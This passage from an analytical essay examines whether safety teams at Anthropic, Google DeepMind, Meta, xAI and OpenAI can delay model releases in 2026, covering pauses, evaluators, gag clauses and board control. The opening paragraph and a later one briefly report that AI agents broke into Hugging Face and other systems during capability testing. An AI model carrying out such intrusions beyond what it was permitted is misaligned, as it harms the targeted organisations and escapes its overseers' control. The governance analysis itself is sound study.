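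In late August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had halted external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Halting evaluations can make a company safer because testing whether a model can break into networks is sometimes dangerous in itself, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown in July. However, it also halts the findings those evaluations would have produced.

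These pauses came six months after Anthropic dropped its broader promise to pause, so it was still willing to stop some work without such a promise. But they are limited evidence of that willingness, because OpenAI was also pausing some of its training that summer, which made Anthropic less likely to fall behind. Pausing some training environments is also much less disruptive than halting all work on more capable models. It is not publicly known whether a safety team asked for the pauses or management decided on them first.

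The company also moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. thezvi puts the company's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September, so this was a little under 3% of the staff. Taking that many engineers off other projects is a real sacrifice, but customers want a reliable service, so some of these engineers were probably doing work the company would have needed even if it had no interest in safety.

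Safety teams may find it harder to win delays now that Anthropic has public shareholders. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those agreements. Spread evenly, it would owe roughly $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a week, whether or not it had a new model to sell. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A team that asked Anthropic to slow that work down would be opposing the core of its business plan.

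The company can still afford to wait, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before it sold shares to the public. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that it will ask investors for patience in its first years on the market while it burns billions, though thezvi considers it profitable already. Rohan Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target, which would be a good test for the safety teams as well.

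### The pledge to embed outside evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators even if other companies did not. That commitment still stood at the time of the October prospectus. In thezvi's interpretation, Anthropic will embed the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

An outside evaluator working inside the company could follow a model for months instead of days. How much this helps the internal teams depends on whether the evaluator needs Anthropic's permission to share findings. An evaluator who does will mostly add to Anthropic's own findings, while one who can go straight to the trust or a regulator could also report a finding that an executive has rejected. An internal evaluator's objection would be harder to dismiss if an outsider had seen the same test results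 and was free to say so.

The terms should also specify what employees may tell the evaluators. Anthropic employees who have followed Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI over his contact with outside evaluators may say little to an embedded evaluator until they have the rules in writing.

### What staff have said

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before version 3.0 took effect. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let values govern actions. He had seen this in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where he said there was constant pressure to set aside what matters most.

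Sharma was senior enough to know how the company treats its safety staff, and he had little reason to flatter it on his way out. But he didn't name a specific bad decision or refused request, so his letter is better evidence of how the work felt than of what the company would have conceded. He also wrote that he had helped develop defences against the use of AI for bioterrorism and put them into production, so at least some of his team's research was put into practice. Both parts of the letter may well be accurate, since a company can adopt a safeguard that fits its plans and still pressure people whose work doesn't.

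In November 2026 Axios reported on fears among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. If employees at two companies with such different structures have similar worries, a trust may do less to make staff feel able to act than its designers hoped. But the people who talk to reporters may not be typical, and staff can fear what AI could do without being afraid to object. Anthropic could distinguish these fears by surveying its evaluators anonymously about whether they had ever wanted to delay a release, whether they had asked for a delay, and what happened.

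### Whether a mission-controlled board helps the teams

Anthropic's structure rests on the idea that directors who don't depend on investors for their seats will support safety work when other directors wouldn't. This helps a team with a particular finding only if the board learns of the finding in time, is willing to act on it, and is obeyed.

Formally, the risk reports and the reviewers' feedback keep the board informed of safety concerns. The prospectus and the policy can show that this process exists, but not whether or when a given warning reached the board. If directors hear about half of the serious findings only after launch, they can act in time on no more than the other half, even if they would sacrifice any amount of profit. Dated board papers would show whether and when directors received the warnings, but companies rarely publish them.

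Willingness to act is also hard to observe. Trustees who own no shares lose nothing if a delay lowers the share price. The founders would lose money, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 242 million Class A shares for each founder, or roughly 1.4% of the company. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each stake would be worth about $21 billion, of which the founder would keep around $4 billion. A delay that lowered the share price by 5% would reduce the amount each founder plans to keep by about $200 million. They may consider that loss worthwhile. In a report carried by HeadTopics, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive.

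Mythos Preview and the summer pauses show that the company will accept some costs, but they don't show who insisted on accepting them. Executives with the same beliefs might have made the same choices under an ordinary board. The trust's contribution would be much clearer if its directors had outvoted the founders on a safety question, or if the trustees had replaced a director who wouldn't support a delay. As a listed company, Anthropic has to disclose changes of directors promptly, so outsiders would learn about a replacement, but probably not about a vote.

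OpenAI's board could not sustain its dismissal of Sam Altman because the staff took his side. Anthropic's lawyers designed its structure partly for stability, but Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to the company while it was setting up the trust, told TheWrap that something similar could happen at Anthropic.

If Anthropic's board dismissed Dario Amodei over a safety dispute, the other founders and the employees might side with him. OpenAI's staff could only threaten to leave, but Anthropic's employees also have votes, which they could use with the founders to overrule the trust. They could also refuse to join the founders and leave the trust's powers intact. An evaluator who wants the board not to back down in such a dispute would therefore need the support of both the trustees and her colleagues, including the engineers whose launch she was trying to delay.

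## Safety teams at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no separate body charged with a public mission. If a chief executive rejects their safety staff's advice, the staff can appeal only to managers, ordinary directors and whoever controls the shareholders' votes. In the same situation, evaluators at Anthropic can hope for help from the trustees, and those at OpenAI from the foundation.

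All five companies can be compared on four points: who can stop a release, whom the head of safety reports to, who controls the safety team's resources, and what happened when the team's advice conflicted with the company's other goals.

### DeepMind's failed attempt at independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. They considered one that non-profit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year. According to the Journal, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

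Independence from Google might have let DeepMind withhold a model it thought unsafe, though DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers. Independence would have helped the safety staff less, because they would still have had to persuade DeepMind's chief executive.

In August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up daily control and became its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs DeepMind and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to staff from Pichai and Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for building the Gemini models and for the Gemini app, which depends on them. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

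A month later Hassabis supported Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. He was sympathetic to the safety teams, but by then he was chair and no longer ran the laboratory. His successor told the Financial Times in November that being at the frontier was "priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

### Who approves a Gemini release

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at DeepMind that approves model releases. The AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers and board members from Google's parent company, Alphabet, advises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most tasks. The council has no stated power to block a launch. DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates its research and projects. In spring 2026 that council's co-chairs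 were the chief operating officer and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability can be released to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The governance section mentions clear responsibilities and a procedure for escalating problems, but names no person or body. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member at the research organisation GovAI complains that the framework doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. Evaluators share in the decision right if they vote in the Launch Review forum, but if they only present their results there, they are closer to the invented team that sent its director a memo.

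The framework does give early, uncertain results an official role, which that invented team lacked. Google sets "alert thresholds" that a model should cross before it becomes dangerous. When a model crosses one, the company must analyse the risk and plan a response. But if Google judges the model is still far from the dangerous level, the plan may include changing the threshold.

Under its framework, Google may also take rivals into account. If another company's public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, Google considers the added risk of its own release to be probably low. This is reasonable for one company, but two developers could each justify a launch by pointing to the other's. The provision also weakens the evaluators' position, as Anthropic's condition about its lead does, because they know Gemini much better than they know a competitor's safeguards.

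Under DeepMind's framework, a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress crosses a threshold that calls for stricter security and a formal argument that the model is safe to deploy. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on its most powerful model, found that AI was automating parts of AI research but not significantly accelerating it end to end. At the end of November Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, credited the recent leap in Gemini's abilities to models that help build their successors. The two statements may be compatible, since automating parts of the work needn't speed up the whole, and newer models had appeared by late November. But an evaluator who wanted to reopen the question would have to challenge a conclusion her employer had just published.

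### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

In 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI researchers into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. In September 2026 it moved a team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studied chatbots' psychological effects on users.

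Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some members of the AI safety team feared they would lose access to the Gemini developers' work and no longer know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff worried about the team's independence.

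Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would help them better inform the safety of its models. King said the team would keep its headcount, computing power and access to DeepMind, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

King promised most of what a team needs to make findings. Global affairs also doesn't launch models, so the team may face less deadline pressure there. But a lobbying department has its own reasons to dislike an embarrassing result, and formal access doesn't replace hearing a developer mention an odd test over lunch. NASA's inspectors lost much of that everyday knowledge when the agency moved them further from the work. Google could settle part of the argument by publishing how many days before each launch the team received the model, before and after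 September.

Other safety staff remained at DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who leads its work on AGI safety and alignment, told Wiblin that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems technically safe. He has an interest in thinking so, but he could be right even if those teams have little say over launches, because much of their work is on how models are trained.

### Contracts that forbade criticism for life

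Google faced criticism in November 2026 after some DeepMind employees in Britain found that their contracts barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. The Washington Post saw one contract and interviewed two current employees. Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some posted an emoji reading "1984", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

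The dispute began with objections to military work rather than to a particular launch. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries, and that she wasn't supposed to criticise the company for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist who had also resigned over military work, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a third former employee says they left because the restrictions in a Google contract were too weak.

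On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently removed the post-employment part of the clause for new hires. In the same statement, quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, the company said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts, so current staff are relying on an executive's assurance.

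British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a warning about danger to health and safety. An evaluator who reasonably believed that a model could help someone build a weapon might therefore be protected, though a researcher who only thought the company was moving too fast would be less sure of protection. One employee told the Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was basically to intimidate people.

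The clause can also weaken objections raised inside the company. A manager has more reason to take an objection seriously if the person making it could resign and tell the public, and a lifelong ban makes it less likely that they would.

Kirsch says he raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed. Nine days after he and Liguori went public, Google promised not to enforce it. If his account is accurate, going public got a result that the formal disclosure had not, although Google may already have been revising its contracts.

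### Holding back Gemini 4 Argon

Google has shown that it will accept some delay. On 30 September it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. Google had released Argon by the end of November.

The restriction came while Google was trying to catch up with its rivals, so it probably hurt the company. Google's tests gave safety staff grounds to ask for it. thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various danger thresholds, though its red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds". It isn't public whether a safety team requested the restriction, the Launch Review forum imposed it, or Pichai decided on it himself.

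### Meta under its founder

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so the other shareholders can't outvote him and he can replace directors who oppose him.

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, The Information reported. Most members went to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The move may have put some of them closer to the engineers they needed to influence, but they no longer had their own leader who could take a shared objection to senior management.

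NPR, citing internal documents, reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product reviews for privacy and social risks. Previously, human reviewers had to approve an update before it went out. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. In effect, the reviewers lost a veto they had held by default. In October, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

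Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new and complex ones. That could make reviewers more effective. If 900 of every 1,000 reviews are routine, the same staff would have ten times as long for each of the other 100. This benefit is lost if the company also dismisses reviewers, or if the questionnaire classifies dangerous products as low-risk. A questionnaire relies on product engineers to recognise risks. In Nahar and colleagues' study, one data scientist immediately said his project raised no concerns, and it would probably have passed such a questionnaire.

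Those reviews mostly concerned ordinary features. Meta's separate framework for its most capable models, published in February 2025, left the judgement of risk to "senior-level decision-makers".

In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. This is the best public evidence that safety advice, or at least a safety concern, can delay a launch at Meta. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful. The public record doesn't show who found the problem or whether the model would otherwise have been ready on time.

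### xAI and the case against safety departments

Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has been part of his company SpaceX since February 2026. In January 2026, Grok was producing sexualised images of real people at users' request. CNN reported that three members of xAI's small safety team, including the head of product safety, had announced in the preceding weeks that they were leaving, and that Musk had complained at a meeting about restrictions on Grok's image generator. xAI tightened those restrictions after a public outcry and inquiries by regulators.

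The following month, two former employees told The Verge about safety at xAI. One called it "a dead org", and the other said Musk regarded safety as a kind of censorship. Both were anonymous and had left the company, so their views may not be typical. Their account fits the CNN report, but neither report shows how many safeguards staff proposed or how many Musk refused.

Musk answered that safety was everyone's job at xAI, and he dismissed a separate safety team as a fake department with no power that exists to reassure outsiders. Researchers who study decoupling have described similar departments. Musk and the European code both make the people who build the product responsible for its risks, but the code adds a separate executive to monitor them. If everyone is responsible and nobody is assigned to check, an engineer who sees a strange test result has to find time to investigate it and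 can't be sure whom to tell.

xAI's own framework of August 2025 goes some way towards naming people. The company said it intended to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. It also set numerical limits, and on one test of honesty under pressure a model had to be dishonest less than half of the time. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument over whether a model has passed. This one is so loose that a very dishonest model could pass, and a risk owner who depends on Musk for her job might hesitate to propose a stricter one.

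### The five companies compared

"Not public" in the table means that company documents and press reports don't settle the question.

| Company | Who can stop a release | To whom the safety lead reports | Who controls the team's resources | What happened when advice was costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The leadership, or a board committee | Not public | Management; Superalignment never got the computing power it was promised | It paused training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026; who insisted is not public |
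| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk reports; the board could order a delay, but the trust can't | Not public; staff can take complaints about the officer to the board | Not public in detail | It limited Mythos Preview and paused some training; who asked is not public |
| Google DeepMind | The Launch Review forum, whose members are not public | The responsibility team is in global affairs; Shah's reporting line is not public | Not public; King promised the moved team its existing staff and computing power | It restricted Argon at first; who asked is not public |
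| Meta | Senior decision-makers, with Zuckerberg able to overrule them | Not public | Not public in detail; management dispersed one team and cut risk staff | It delayed a Muse model; who asked is not public |
| xAI | Not public; Musk has the last word in practice | Not public | Not public | It restricted image generation after a public outcry; no delay at a safety team's request is public |

The last column is the most encouraging, because four of the five companies gave something up in 2026 and cited safety. However, it is repeatedly unclear whether a safety team's advice caused the decision. For example, an executive could postpone a launch after reading about a rival's accident, without consulting anyone.

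### Whether a controlling owner weakens safety teams

The case against a controlling owner is that nobody can overrule him. If Zuckerberg rejects an evaluator's warning, she cannot appeal to a higher body inside Meta, and the directors who might take her side need his consent to keep their seats. Staff may also stop raising objections they expect him to dislike, especially if he has criticized such objections in public.

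The same power can also help a safety team. If the team convinces the owner, the owner can stop a launch within hours, and a product director who disagrees has no one to appeal to either. Anthropic's trust has no comparably quick way to force a delay.

A calculation with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose that a single owner supports the safety team and has a 30% chance of changing his mind within a year. The team then has a 30% chance of losing his support. Now suppose that seven directors, who decide by majority, all support the team, and that each independently has the same 30% chance of changing sides. At least four would have to do so, and the chance of that is about 13%. If everyone starts out opposed, the figures apply in reverse, and the team has a 30% chance of winning over the owner but only 13% of winning over the board. A board therefore protects whatever position the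 team already has, good or bad. (The advantage shrinks if the directors tend to follow a founder, because they no longer decide independently.)

Zuckerberg controlled Meta when it broke up the Responsible AI team, when it automated its reviews and when it delayed the Muse model. Meta's treatment of safety work changed under the same owner, so its record does not fit well with the claim that controlling owners are always harmful.

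Companies without a single owner have also weakened their safety teams. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team while a non-profit controlled the company. Votes are also concentrated at companies other than Meta and xAI. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of its votes, and Anthropic's founders jointly control a narrow majority of its votes on most matters. Zuckerberg and Musk differ in that each controls the votes alone and also runs his company day to day.

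Such an owner's backing of a safety team amounts to sponsorship, which lasts only as long as he remains convinced, unless he turns it into something harder to reverse, such as a published rule that a particular test result delays a launch. California's law would then make it harder for a large developer to ignore the rule or quietly change it.

### Why five companies can't isolate the effect of structure

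Nobody has had the five companies' safety teams ranked by actual capacity to act by someone who didn't know who owned the companies. Even if such a ranking put Meta and xAI in the last two places, which would be the clearest possible pattern, it would be weak evidence that ownership matters. Five companies form ten possible pairs, so that pair would come last one time in ten if ownership made no difference.

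The companies also differ in many ways besides structure. Google can pay for a delay from its advertising income, while Anthropic has enormous computing bills. Meta's advertisers may care about different faults than the businesses that buy Claude do. The founders had different beliefs about AI before they chose a structure, and Anthropic's founders chose a trust partly because they were already worried. Four such differences, each with two possible values, would give sixteen combinations, and five companies can cover at most five of them.

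Facing similar competition doesn't solve this, because the companies react to one another. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic had less to lose by pausing too. The July break-ins gave several developers a reason for caution at the same time; Blueprint for Free Speech lists a Meta model among those involved, alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff also move between companies, so a determined safety researcher who leaves one company may join another, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024.

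Differences in secrecy also distort the comparison. OpenAI's disputes are well known partly because so many former employees have described them. A company whose staff believe they are never allowed to criticise it can appear to have fewer disputes than it does.

Following one company as its structure changes would be more informative, as Kalev and colleagues did with American workplaces. DeepMind's responsibility team is an unusually good case. If King's promise holds, the same 90 people will keep their computers and access but have different bosses. Researchers could compare how early the team saw each model, how many of its recommendations the developers carried out and how many launches it delayed before and after the move. DeepMind also got a new head a month before the move, so the study would also need to follow the safety researchers who stayed behind, for comparison. If only the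 team that moved lost influence, the new reporting line would be the most likely cause.
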